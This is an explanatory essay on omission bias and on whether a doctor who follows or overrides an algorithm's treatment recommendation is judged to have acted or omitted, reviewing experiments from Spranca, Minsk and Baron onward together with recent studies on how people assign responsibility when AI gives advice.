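# Whether following an algorithmic recommendation counts as an omission or an action

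## The puzzle, and the research on omission bias behind it

An omission occurs when someone could have changed an outcome by acting but did not. A commission occurs when someone brings about an outcome by acting. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Most research on it dates from 1990 or later and uses short written stories in which it is obvious who acted and who did not.

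The difference between an omission and an action becomes less obvious once an algorithm recommends a course. A person can follow the recommendation or override it, and either response may involve intervening or holding back. "Doing nothing" can then mean not intervening or not overriding the recommendation. Perhaps people come to feel or judge following as an omission and overriding as a commission. This supposed shift, reclassification for short, is a hypothesis that could well be false.

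A doctor has a patient who may develop a blood clot. A blood thinner makes a clot less likely but may cause a bleed, and either can be fatal. Without an algorithm, giving the drug is clearly a commission and withholding it an omission. Now suppose that software in the hospital's record system estimates the patient's risks and recommends either giving the drug or withholding it.

| Algorithm's advice | Doctor's response | Physical conduct | Stance toward the advice | Harm that may follow |
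|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Follows | Gives the drug | Agrees | Bleed |
| Treat | Overrides | Withholds the drug | Departs | Clot |
| Withhold | Follows | Withholds the drug | Agrees | Clot |
| Withhold | Overrides | Gives the drug | Departs | Bleed |

"Doing nothing" can mean taking no physical action or not departing from the advice. When the algorithm advises withholding a drug, the two meanings agree, because a doctor who follows the advice does nothing in either sense and a doctor who overrides it does something in both. When the algorithm advises treatment, they conflict. A doctor who follows the advice gives the drug but doesn't depart from the advice, while a doctor who overrides it departs from the advice by giving nothing. These two cases create the puzzle, and only they can settle it, because an experiment in which the algorithm always advises withholding can't distinguish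 people who go by whether the doctor physically acts from people who go by whether the doctor departs from the advice.

Doctors at a children's hospital in Nashville received this kind of advice to treat 287 times between late 2020 and early 2022. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which a prediction model calculated each patient's chance of a clot every day. A blood specialist reviewed patients whose chance reached 2.5% and, where a drug to prevent clots seemed suitable, advised the treating team to start it. The teams did so in 74 cases (25.8%) and declined in 213. Several said they feared bleeding, although none of the 74 treated patients had major bleeding.

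This looks like omission bias in the ordinary physical sense, where withholding treatment is the omission, and the advice seems to have done little to make withholding feel like the bolder choice. But the teams also gave ordinary clinical reasons, such as a patient being about to go home, and they heard the advice from a human colleague who didn't pass on the model's number. Declining also didn't clearly harm patients, since clot rates did not differ between the groups once Walker and colleagues adjusted for predicted risk. The trial therefore shows that doctors often override advice to treat, but not how they saw their own decision when they did so.

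### The experiments of Spranca, Minsk and Baron

Much of what psychologists believe about omission bias goes back to *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). The researchers wanted considered judgments, so they paid subjects by the hour, asked for written reasons, and presented each story's endings side by side to make the differences clear.

Their first experiment had 57 students as subjects. In one story a club tennis player, John, must play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing and Lendl gets a stomach ache. In another, Lendl orders the dressing unprompted and John, who could have warned him, says nothing. Subjects rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) down to −100. Of the 57, 37 (65%)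 rated each omission as less bad than either matching commission, and one did the reverse. (The commission here is itself a recommendation, as it happens, but subjects judged the man who gave the advice and not the man who took it.)

The other story concerns Ellen, who sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, a fellow townsman. She either tells the police that the innocent driver caused it or keeps quiet. This time 39 subjects (68%) rated the omissions as less bad, and none rated them as worse. Among subjects who rated the two differently, the gap ranged from 1 to 70 points, with a mean of 27.6.

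Subjects mostly defended the distinction by appealing to causation. Of the 26 who showed the bias in the tennis story and gave intelligible answers about causation, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness when he spoke up, and that they rated him worse for this reason.

Subjects may have judged silence less harshly because it suggests a weaker wish to harm. Experiment 2 addressed this by changing the stories so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself, and Ellen is about to lie when she hears the police reach the false conclusion on their own. The intention is then the same whether or not the character speaks, and 33 of 36 subjects said so for each story. The bias was smaller but remained. Of the 35 subjects who saw equal intentions in at least one story, 12 still judged the commission worse, and none judged the omission worse. Spranca and colleagues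 point out that they had also changed the response format and left out the outcome, so the drop from about two thirds to one third does not measure how much of the original effect came from intention.

In the third experiment, the same subjects read about Sam, a mechanic who sees a runaway train and can switch it to another track. Two men are working on one track and three on the other. The experiment tests whether people react more strongly to all actions or only to harmful ones. If they react more strongly to all actions, they should judge switching the train toward three men to be worse than letting it roll toward three, and switching it toward two to be better, by a similar amount, than letting it roll toward two. Of 32 usable answers, 21 ranked switching toward three below failing to switch away from three, and none ranked it above. For the better outcome, 10 subjects preferred the switch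 and 9 preferred leaving the train alone. Subjects therefore gave harmful action extra blame without giving helpful action a matching amount of credit. Two subjects even ranked leaving three men in danger above switching the train toward two.

Experiment 4 most closely resembles the case of the doctor with the blood thinner. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A second version swaps the two risks. Forty-eight subjects rated both options, from −100 to 100, as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official. Averaged over both versions, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating. The gap was 11 points for the physician, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, though the differences between roles were not statistically significant.

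Outright reversals were much rarer. Subjects still favored doing nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and favored treating in 2% of those where doing nothing was safer. One subject who saw that the procedure was less risky added that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

So a typical subject in this experiment did choose the safer option, and merely liked it less when it required a procedure. Spranca and colleagues are frank about this. Most subjects in most of their experiments, they write, did not distinguish omissions from commissions at all. They also noticed a few who preferred treating on the ground that it is better to do something than to wait passively, and suggested that this intuition might win out in situations where people expect action. An algorithm that has just advised treatment might create exactly such a situation. (Two further experiments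 broke the distinction down into features such as bodily movement.)

### How well the finding has held up

Showing subjects both endings side by side makes it easy to equate the intentions, but it also encourages subjects to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore reran the tennis and witness stories in a preregistered study of 313 American online participants, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Participants again rated the commissions as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victim more money after a commission, by 0.53 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively. These are medium-sized effects by the usual conventions.

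Based on earlier work on regret, Jamison and colleagues expected participants to attribute more regret to the person who acted, but participants attributed slightly more to the one who kept silent. Participants may have been thinking of a schemer's regret at not having done more to make the scheme succeed, as the paper suggests, or they may have been unwilling to attribute remorse to people they had already condemned. In either case, a rating of how much regret someone else feels is a poor measure of blame.

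A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found nearly the same figure, 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The interval includes both rather small and large effects. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, with some sign that journals had favored positive findings. The pooled effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

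This last difference matters for the doctor. Blame is how much other people fault a decision-maker, and felt responsibility is how much the decision-maker feels answerable for the outcome. One can change without the other. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) criticize researchers for having lumped together people's own choices and their judgments of other people's choices, when the explanations may have little in common. For instance, someone may avoid acting because they expect to regret it, but expected regret doesn't explain why a bystander condemns a stranger.

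The evidence for omission bias is broader for blame than for people's own choices. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) asked people to rate twelve kinds of offense, from cheating in an exam to physical injury, and omissions were rated less wrong than actions in eleven of them. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (2017), a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in participants' own choices. A jury's leniency toward a doctor's omission therefore doesn't prove that the doctor felt less responsible for it.

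### Vaccines, and the objection of Connolly and Reb

The best-known evidence on decisions concerns vaccination. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran the original study in 1990, and Baron and Ritov (1994) summarize one of its experiments in *Reference points and omission bias*. Subjects imagined that a flu epidemic would give their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Subjects gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate up to just under 10 in 10,000. Most answered well below 9, and those who did averaged about 5, as if one death from the vaccine weighed as much as two from the flu. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

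*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein 2012), a reprint of the study, reports that reluctance grew when subjects heard that the deaths would fall within a particular risk group, even though the overall probability stayed the same and no test for membership was available. Reluctance fell sharply when they heard that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu anyway.

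Baron and Ritov explain much of this through the baseline, the option against which people compare a choice. If not vaccinating is the baseline, people count deaths from the vaccine as losses and deaths prevented as gains, and they give losses more weight. If they are told that the children killed by the vaccine would have died without it, they no longer have separate losses and gains to compare. The explanation does not easily account for subjects who would accept no vaccine deaths at all, since they would have to give the lives saved no weight.

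Some evidence suggests that these answers match real conduct. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, the 43 who had refused the vaccine showed more omission bias on a hypothetical question, even after controlling for their beliefs about its risks. According to the public-radio station KVNF (2015), the objecting parents would on average tolerate up to 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from a vaccine against a flu that killed 10 per 10,000.

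Something similar seems to happen with blood thinners. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) concluded that doctors who had seen a patient bleed on the blood thinner warfarin may prescribe it less afterwards, but may not change their habits after harm possibly due to *not* prescribing it. A scoping review, *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), covers a case report in which clinicians looked back on the case of a 15-year-old boy with a clot and thought they had feared a bleed from treatment more than the spread of the clot. Neither is a clean test of omission bias. Doctors can trace a bleed to warfarin more easily than they can trace a stroke to its absence, so they may simply be learning from the harm they can trace.

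The sharpest criticism of the vaccine research came from Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* They argued that earlier studies had not convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not automatically be a bias. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults to make the decision. When the risks of disease and vaccine balanced, a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate, though a general preference for inaction should have led them to decline. The regret they expected to feel if things went badly predicted their intentions, and it pushed some toward the vaccine and others away from it. In follow-up studies, few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choice.

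Connolly and Reb also blamed the measures, because asking people whether they would vaccinate can give a different result from asking for the exact death rate at which they would stop. Lemli and Landy (2025) support this concern in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, though they studied cancer treatments rather than vaccines. They found that people ranked the same two treatments differently depending on whether they chose between them or supplied the number that would make them equally good. The average of 5 in 10,000 is therefore probably less reliable than it looks.

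Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, responded with new data in which the bias did appear under methods they considered appropriate. They also found a small normality bias, meaning a stronger reaction to harm from unusual conduct, but said it could not account for the omission bias. They conceded that some of their subjects were biased toward action, and that the omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and much less on the difference between action and inaction. They maintained that the bias deserves concern even if only a substantial minority shows it. This claim is more modest than "people prefer inaction" and, given the evidence since, easier to defend.

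Vaccination may be a poor guide to the rest of medicine. Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, found that people mostly prefer whichever medicine carries the lower risk, but give side effects more weight when the medicine is a vaccine. People's choices also depend on whom they are deciding for. In an online study of 2,400 people that Scientific American described, a flu carried a 10% chance of death and the vaccine a 5% chance. Participants playing a doctor, a parent or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. A doctor considering a blood thinner for a patient may therefore be less prone to omission bias than the patient.

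### Who decides which option is doing nothing

The question in Connolly and Reb's title, "Where's the 'omission'?", deserves a more literal reading than it got in the vaccine debate. If a clinic vaccinates every child on schedule, a parent has to speak up to prevent the injection, so it is unclear whether refusing is still the omission. Ritov and Baron's subjects didn't face this question, because the story they read presented the vaccine as an intervention and the flu as what would otherwise happen.

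The other experiments work in the same way. Sam's train, for example, rolls toward one track unless he touches the switch. Jamison and colleagues went further by requiring participants to answer five comprehension questions correctly before rating anything, partly to make sure they understood the story's distinction between commission and omission. This is good practice for a replication, but it also means that participants who distinguished the two differently had no way to record their view.

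Whether a choice is labeled an omission or an action sometimes depends on a single detail. In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (2021), a trial with written cases, respondents had one intensive-care bed left. In one version, they chose between an urgent patient and a patient without symptoms who was due for planned surgery. In another, the surgical patient already had a reservation, and respondents could keep it or cancel it to admit an urgent patient. The researchers labeled keeping the reservation the "omission". The bed and the kinds of patients competing for it are much the same in both versions, but the existing reservation makes giving the bed to the surgical patient count as doing nothing.

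All of this research assumes that one option is doing nothing and that researchers can identify which one when they design the study. That assumption is harmless for most of the stories, since hardly anyone would dispute the label, but it causes problems when an algorithm advises treatment. Suppose subjects blame a doctor who withheld a blood thinner against advice, and whose patient died of a clot, more than a doctor who gave it on advice, and whose patient bled. From the same answers, a researcher who counts giving the drug as the action would report the opposite of omission bias, while one who counts departing from the advice as the action would report ordinary omission bias. A skeptic could say that neither label explains the blame, because ignoring sound advice looks careless whether the advice is to treat or not.

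## Which features make conduct look like an omission

Omissions tend to share four features. When John, the tennis player in the story by Spranca and colleagues, lets Lendl order the peppery dressing, he keeps still, and Lendl's own order leads to the stomach ache. Lendl would have fallen ill even if John had stayed at home, and John would have behaved no differently if he had never heard of Lendl's allergy. A typical commission has none of these features, so in most stories it makes no difference which of them people respond to. But when a doctor gives a blood thinner on an algorithm's advice, the doctor's conduct has some of the features and lacks others.

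### Seven features, one story each

Spranca and colleagues tried to separate the features in their last two experiments. For Experiment 5, they listed seven features and wrote a story about each, with "you" as the wrongdoer. Twenty-seven subjects rated how immoral each ending was and explained their ratings. Where possible, the stories compared two commissions, or two omissions, that differed in only one feature. The table shows how many subjects gave the worse rating to the ending that the researchers expected to be judged worse. Entries with two numbers cover two comparisons.

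| Feature | What differed between the endings | Experiment 5 (of 27) | Experiment 6 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether a radio message would have gone astray without the soldier | 14 and 14 (52%) | 7 and 7 |
| Movement | Whether a shopper picks up $100 or silently keeps a mistaken credit | 12 (44%) | 5 |
| Another cause | Whether a car rolls away because of a push or because of faulty brakes | 9 (33%) | 4 |
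| Repeatability | Whether a student could cheat the same way again | 9 (33%) | 2 |
| Number of ways | Whether an official has nine ways or one to give a friend a weak prosecutor | 5 (19%) and 9 (33%) | 1 and 0 |
| Detectability | Whether onlookers could see a shopper take someone's change | 4 (15%) | 1 |
| Shared responsibility | Whether a second witness also misleads the police | 4 (15%) and 3 (11%) | 1 and 1 |

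In the presence story, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by making sure a radio message never arrives. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it alone. In another, the soldier blocks the antenna by standing next to it and doesn't step aside. Both are omissions, but in the second the message would have arrived if the soldier had not been there. Fourteen subjects judged blocking the antenna to be worse. Fourteen also judged it worse to turn the antenna the wrong way than to walk away from one that works only while the soldier stands beside it.

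The movement comparison is less well controlled. In one case, a cashier credits $100 to your account by mistake and you say nothing. In the other, the cashier puts the $100 on the counter and you reach out and take it. Twelve subjects thought taking the cash was worse, but some of them pointed out that the store could more easily discover the mistaken credit, which has nothing to do with movement.

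In the "another cause" scenario, an angry man wants his neighbor's parked car to roll down a hill. In one ending, he pushes it. In another, the car's brakes are faulty and he moves a rock out of its way. In a third, the brakes are also faulty, but he merely fails to stop the car with a rock. Nine subjects thought pushing the car was worse than moving the rock. Eighteen (67%) thought moving the rock was worse than failing to stop the car, although the faulty brakes were equally a cause in both endings. The presence of another cause thus made the man's action seem less bad to some subjects, but most still distinguished between what he did and what he let happen.

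Presence seemed to influence subjects most, but they rarely gave it as a reason. They mentioned it only 14 times in their written explanations, compared with 35 mentions of another cause and 49 of the plain difference between acting and not acting. Perhaps they found it hard to put into words, so in Experiment 6 Spranca and colleagues gave them a list of possible reasons. Subjects said which of two endings, if either, was more immoral, then marked each listed feature as irrelevant or as making one ending worse. Of 32 recruits, 12 rated all endings as equal or gave reasons unrelated to the list, which left 20 for the analysis.

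Only presence clearly mattered by itself. In both of its comparisons, seven subjects saw a moral difference, and all seven saw it in the expected direction. If the direction were random, the probability of this would be 1 in 128. For another cause, the count was four out of four, which has a probability of 1 in 16, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. For movement it was five out of five, but the story still had the flaw about the store's records. These numbers are small. The counts for presence and another cause differ by only three people, and seven is less than a quarter of the original participants.

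Experiment 6 also added an eighth feature, knowledge, which is whether the actor would have done the same without knowing that they could affect the outcome. When subjects compared ordinary omissions with commissions, between 3 and 12 of the 20 marked knowledge as relevant. Spranca and colleagues include it among the features that matter even without the others, but this goes further than their data, because no two endings differed in knowledge alone. What happens in an actor's absence usually also happens when the actor is present but unaware, so subjects who marked both features may have been responding to the same consideration.

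Subjects in both experiments judged how immoral an ending was, but were not asked whether it was an omission. The experiments also involved cheats and saboteurs, whereas the doctor is trying to help.

### Whether these features matter because of what they imply about causes

The actor's presence, the actor's knowledge and any other cause of the harm all bear on whether the actor caused it. Spranca and colleagues suggest that people judge blame by cause, and judge cause by asking what would have happened if the actor had been absent or unaware. Most of their biased subjects in the tennis story had said something similar. In a later study by Jamison and colleagues, participants rated commissions as more causal and more intentional than omissions, by 0.21 to 0.58 standard deviations.

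Moral judgments can also influence causal judgments. *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations* (Cushman and Young, 2011) cites a study of a driver who crashes on a slick road. People thought he had done more to cause the crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Someone who already thinks commissions are worse than omissions might call them more causal for that reason.

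Cushman and Young wrote stories in which nobody does anything wrong. Ed is driving to the theater with a cord hanging out of his car, and he lets the cord knock a rock off a cliff because slowing down would make him late. Jack, in the same hurry, could slow down so that his cord stops a rock that is about to fall, but he drives on. Twenty people who read stories of this kind saw actions as more causal than omissions, with average ratings of 1.80 and 3.79 on a scale from 1 (caused it very much) to 7 (not at all). Their moral ratings of the two were nearly identical. Another 20 people read versions with lives at stake, in which the rock is a climber and the driver has five dying passengers instead of a trip to the theater. The causal gap was similar (2.27 against 4.20), but these readers also rated the actions as morally worse.

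People see actions as more causal than omissions even when there is nothing to condemn, but this causal difference may not produce the moral one. In a second experiment, with 500 participants, Cushman and Young removed the causal link by having the harmful plan fail. If the moral difference depends on causation, it should disappear in that case. On a 7-point scale of wrongness, participants rated actions 0.17 points worse than omissions when the plan succeeded and 0.32 points worse when the harm was an accident. When the plan failed, they rated omissions slightly worse. This pattern fits the prediction, but the differences are tiny.

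The third experiment relied on an earlier finding that people consider causation more when deciding on punishment than when judging wrongness. If causation explains why people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, the gap should be larger for punishment. It was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. Cushman and Young note that American law also punishes harmful actions more often than harmful omissions, so participants may just have been following the law.

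Together, these findings are decent evidence that people blame actions more than omissions largely because they see actions as causing more. This agrees with Baron and Ritov's view that what mainly matters is how directly someone causes harm. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) reports a result that fits less well. When someone could have rescued a victim but instead pressed a button that plainly did nothing, people condemned them as harshly as someone who directly caused the death. Pressing the button left evidence that the person had made a choice.

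### The doctor's four cases

The table below lists each feature as a question about the doctor with the blood thinner. A "yes" always means that the conduct resembles an omission. The answers assume that a doctor who treats the patient orders the drug personally.

| Advice | Response and harm | Did the doctor keep still? | Is there another salient cause? | Would the harm have happened without the doctor? | Would a doctor unaware of the choice have done the same? |
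|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Follows, patient bleeds | No | Yes, the algorithm | Only if the system would have proceeded by itself | Only if the system would have proceeded by itself |
| Treat | Overrides, patient has a clot | Yes | Yes, the illness | Yes, unless the system would have proceeded by itself | Yes, unless the system would have proceeded by itself |
| Withhold | Follows, patient has a clot | Yes | Yes, the illness and the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
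| Withhold | Overrides, patient bleeds | No | No | No | No |

When the algorithm advises withholding, following has every feature of an omission and overriding has none, as they would without any reclassification.

When the algorithm advises treatment, these tests still mostly classify following the advice as an action and overriding it as an omission. A doctor who follows the advice has to order the drug, so following fails the movement test. It also fails the absence test in an ordinary hospital system, where the advice stays on the screen until someone acts on it. Following passes only the test about another cause, since the algorithm recommended the drug. Overriding passes all the tests, including that one, because the illness causes the clot.

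Some software asks the doctor to click "decline", which could change this. The experiment with the useless button suggests that even a click with no physical effect on the patient can make an omission look worse. What the system does when nobody responds matters more. If it orders the drug unless someone objects, the bleed would have happened in the doctor's absence, while the clot would have happened only because the doctor stepped in. By the absence test, following then looks like the omission. The doctor may also be able to follow the recommendation without moving.

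What counts as a doctor's "absence" is unclear in a hospital, since an absent doctor usually has a replacement. If the colleague on duty would have followed the same advice, the first doctor could point out that the patient would have bled anyway. But a doctor can't assume that a colleague would have followed it, since the teams in the Nashville trial declined most such advice.

The knowledge test and the absence test mostly give the same result, but they could differ for a doctor who approves every recommendation in a long list without reading it. This doctor would have ordered the drug whether or not there seemed to be a choice, but the patient would not have received it without the doctor's approval. Experiment 6 didn't test knowledge separately, so it is unclear whether people would judge this doctor more leniently. They might well consider the failure to read the list a separate fault.

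### How much an algorithm takes away from the doctor's part

If following advice to treat resembles an omission in only one respect, whether people see it as an omission depends largely on how strongly they respond to that feature. Causal discounting is the tendency to see one cause as weaker when another is in view, a principle that Spranca and colleagues take from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Discounting is often sensible, since you are less responsible for harm that someone forces you to do. Spranca and colleagues suspect that people also discount a person's choice when the other cause doesn't reduce the difference that choice made.

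People seem to hold a human less responsible when an AI system is involved. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked participants about a driver who crashes while using an AI assistant. On a 200-point scale, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, but still 68 points more responsible than the assistant. In a smaller study, the story had a warning device that wasn't described as AI, and the driver's rating fell by 17 points, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with mere tools. That is plausible for the devices, because the AI assistant's rating rose by 47 points and the ordinary device's did not rise. But for the driver, a fall of 17 points isn't so different from a fall of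 28. The assistant was also there to help prevent the crash, so its role differs from that of an algorithm whose advice leads to a bleed.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes an experiment in which the AI does start the harm. It tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person obeys. Participants rated the person's causal role at about 83 out of 100 and the AI's at about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person thought of the hacking, the ratings were 92 and 25. People therefore saw an instructing AI as a substantial cause, particularly when it had also chosen the means, but still considered the person who carried out the instruction the main cause. An algorithm that names the drug resembles the first version more than the second. However, no participants read a version without an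 AI, so the results don't show how much the AI's instruction reduced the person's perceived causal role.

Carro and Lagnado also found that, in a similar story where a person instructs an AI, adding the AI's developer lowered ratings of the person but hardly changed those of the AI. Perhaps people divide responsibility mainly among humans. If so, mentioning the company that sold the hospital its software might reduce the responsibility people assign to the doctor more than mentioning the software would.

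*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on advice. Decision-makers could keep a sum of money or give part of it to a charity, and 633 evaluators could then spend up to 20 points of their own to punish them. Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, and 4.34 when an adviser had recommended it. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no difference to the punishment. Decision-makers selected either option on a screen, so neither was "doing nothing", and a difference in bodily movement can't explain the drop.

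Discounting can explain only half of what the evaluators did. They punished the selfish choice more when the adviser had recommended giving (6.12 points) than when there was no advice. Advice to give doesn't remove any other cause of selfishness, so discounting can't explain that increase. Leib and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that ignoring such advice makes the selfishness look more deliberate. If the same results held for doctors, a doctor who followed bad advice would receive perhaps a fifth less blame, even if nobody mistook the order for an omission.

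### Bennett's objection

Spranca and colleagues think people *should* not discount the doctor's part, and they rely on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. *Morality and Consequences* (Bennett, 1980) compares three cases in which John pushes a vehicle toward a cliff, kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, or fails to put a rock in its path. Bennett separates the third case from the other two by counting possible movements. Only a few of the ways John could move would dislodge the rock, whereas almost anything he does, from standing still to dancing, is a way of not putting one there. Ordering a drug and not ordering it differ in the same way.

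Bennett then argues that this difference can't matter morally. If your conduct led to a disaster, it is no defense that most of your alternatives would have led to it too. The first question is whether you could have behaved so that the disaster didn't happen. Spranca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other causes. As long as a different choice would have changed the outcome, the other causes are background conditions, like the presence of air.

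By this standard the doctor is equally involved in all four cases, because in each the other response would have prevented the harm. This is true even when the system orders the drug unless someone objects. The bleed would then have happened in the doctor's absence, so following the recommendation passes the absence test, but the doctor was present and could have stopped it. The outcome is outside the doctor's control only if the drug would have been given despite any objection.

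The objection is about how people ought to judge, so it can't show that the experiments misdescribed how their subjects judge. It also depends on having identified the right distinction. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), Bennett wonders whether people have the distinction defined by possible movements in mind when they treat harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions. Experiment 6 gives some reason for this doubt, since the number of ways to bring about an outcome mattered to almost none of its subjects.

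Bennett allows that omissions often deserve less blame, because people who fail to prevent harm often didn't know they could, or could have done so only with great difficulty. But these excuses are separate from the fact of omission, and people who act sometimes have them too. A doctor who followed bad advice because nothing in the patient's record suggested it was bad has such an excuse, whether the advice was to give a drug or to withhold it.

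## The recommendation as the new baseline

The tests of movement, absence and knowledge compare the doctor with someone who keeps still, stays away or doesn't know there is a choice. People may also compare the doctor with someone who does the normal thing. On a ward where nearly every patient gets a blood thinner, the baseline is treatment. A doctor who withholds the drug does nothing, and the illness causes any clot, but colleagues will probably ask why the doctor withheld it. If an algorithm's advice can move the baseline in the same way, a doctor who follows advice to treat might avoid the extra blame that people attach to harmful actions, even though ordering a drug is an action in almost every respect.

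### Three baselines that usually coincide

An investor who leaves her shares alone does nothing, keeps things as they are, and behaves as most investors do on most days. Inaction, the status quo and normal conduct are three different baselines, but they coincide so often that people easily mistake them for one.

In a hospital, keeping things as they are, doing nothing, and doing what is normal can be three different things. Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner and the prescription runs out tonight. The doctor has to write an order to continue the treatment, and it ends if the doctor does nothing. Whether ending it is normal depends on what doctors usually do with such patients at this stage.

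Early research did not distinguish the first two baselines. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who introduced the term "status quo bias", defined it as a tendency to do nothing or to stick with a current or previous decision. According to *Potential determinants of deductible uptake in health insurance*, Ritov and Baron saw two claims in this definition, that people like the current state and that they dislike taking action to change it.

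### Inaction and the status quo

Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo by using stories in which things change unless someone acts, as a prescription runs out if nobody renews it. Subjects preferred inaction even when it brought the change. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from an action, whether the action altered the status quo or preserved it. According to Baron and Ritov's later summary, subjects had no preference for the status quo when both options required an action, but they still preferred inaction when both options led to something new.

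This suggests that status quo bias is mostly omission bias, but Maurice Schweitzer later found that people favored the status quo even when neither option was an omission. In their own 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov also found some attachment to the status quo, separate from the preference for omissions. People therefore seem to use both the status quo and inaction as baselines.

The first of the 1994 experiments tested which baseline people use when they imagine how someone feels about an outcome. Sixty-two students at Ben-Gurion University read about two shareholders in company A. One considers switching to company B but stays with A, and the other switches to B. Each earns 6,000 shekels but would have earned 10,000 by making the other choice. Both are richer than they were, so neither outcome matches the status quo. When asked who feels better, 42 students (68%) chose the shareholder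 who had done nothing and 19 chose the one who had switched. The result was almost identical (42 against 18) in another version, where both shareholders lost money and could have lost less.

If people compared each outcome with the status quo and simply gave more weight to actions, they would expect a profit of 6,000 shekels to feel better when it came from an action. The students thought it would feel worse, so they were apparently comparing the 6,000 shekels with the larger profit the shareholder had missed. When the shareholders got the better of the two possible outcomes, slightly more students thought the one who had switched felt better, but these majorities were small enough to be due to chance.

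Baron and Ritov take this pattern as support for norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people react more strongly to an event when its cause is abnormal, because they can easily imagine the normal alternative. Actions count as abnormal because it is easier to imagine not doing something one did than doing something one didn't do. An action therefore makes a bad result feel worse and a good result feel better. But the experiment concerns regret, not blame.

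### Inaction and normal conduct

If actions provoke strong reactions because they are usually the less normal option, then omission bias may largely be a normality bias. Researchers can test this only with cases where acting is normal and not acting is unusual.

Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, wrote such cases for 211 students who served as mock jurors. A doctor is treating a woman with colon cancer. After routine tests, he either switches her treatment or keeps her on the current one. In half of the versions she ends up on the conventional treatment, which most patients receive, and in the other half on an unconventional one. In every version, she dies, her family sues, and three credible experts testify that she would have lived free of cancer on the other treatment.

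In a second experiment, 92 mock jurors judged a financial adviser whose client had inherited $1,000,000 in shares. The adviser either kept the shares or replaced them, and the client ended up with either conventional or unconventional shares. Within a year, those shares were worth $300,000. The table shows how many jurors found the adviser negligent.

| Defendant's decision | Unconventional result | Conventional result |
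|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched the treatment | 68% | 48% |
| Doctor kept the treatment | 62% | 50% |
| Adviser replaced the shares | 68% | 45% |
| Adviser kept the shares | 57% | 48% |

Overall, jurors were about as likely to find the doctor negligent when he had switched the treatment (58%) as when he had kept it (56%). Jurors who awarded damages gave an average of $1.9 million when he had switched and $1.7 million when he had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whether the treatment was conventional mattered much more. After jurors deliberated in groups of three to six, 76% of juries found against the doctor who had used the unconventional treatment, compared with 50% for the conventional one. Individual jurors also thought that the unconventional doctor had done more to cause the death and deserved more blame for it. They did not report more anger or other negative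 emotions, which suggests that the effect came from how they reasoned about the case. In the case about the adviser, ratings of his responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.7 with unconventional shares and 3.7 with conventional ones.

Prentice and Koehler go too far in concluding that the normality bias far outweighs the omission bias. Their medical experiment had only about a hundred jurors on each side of the comparison between switching and keeping the status quo, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. More importantly, the doctor who doesn't switch is still treating the patient, so he isn't doing nothing in the way that a doctor who withholds a blood thinner is. The adviser who leaves the shares alone comes closer to a pure omission.

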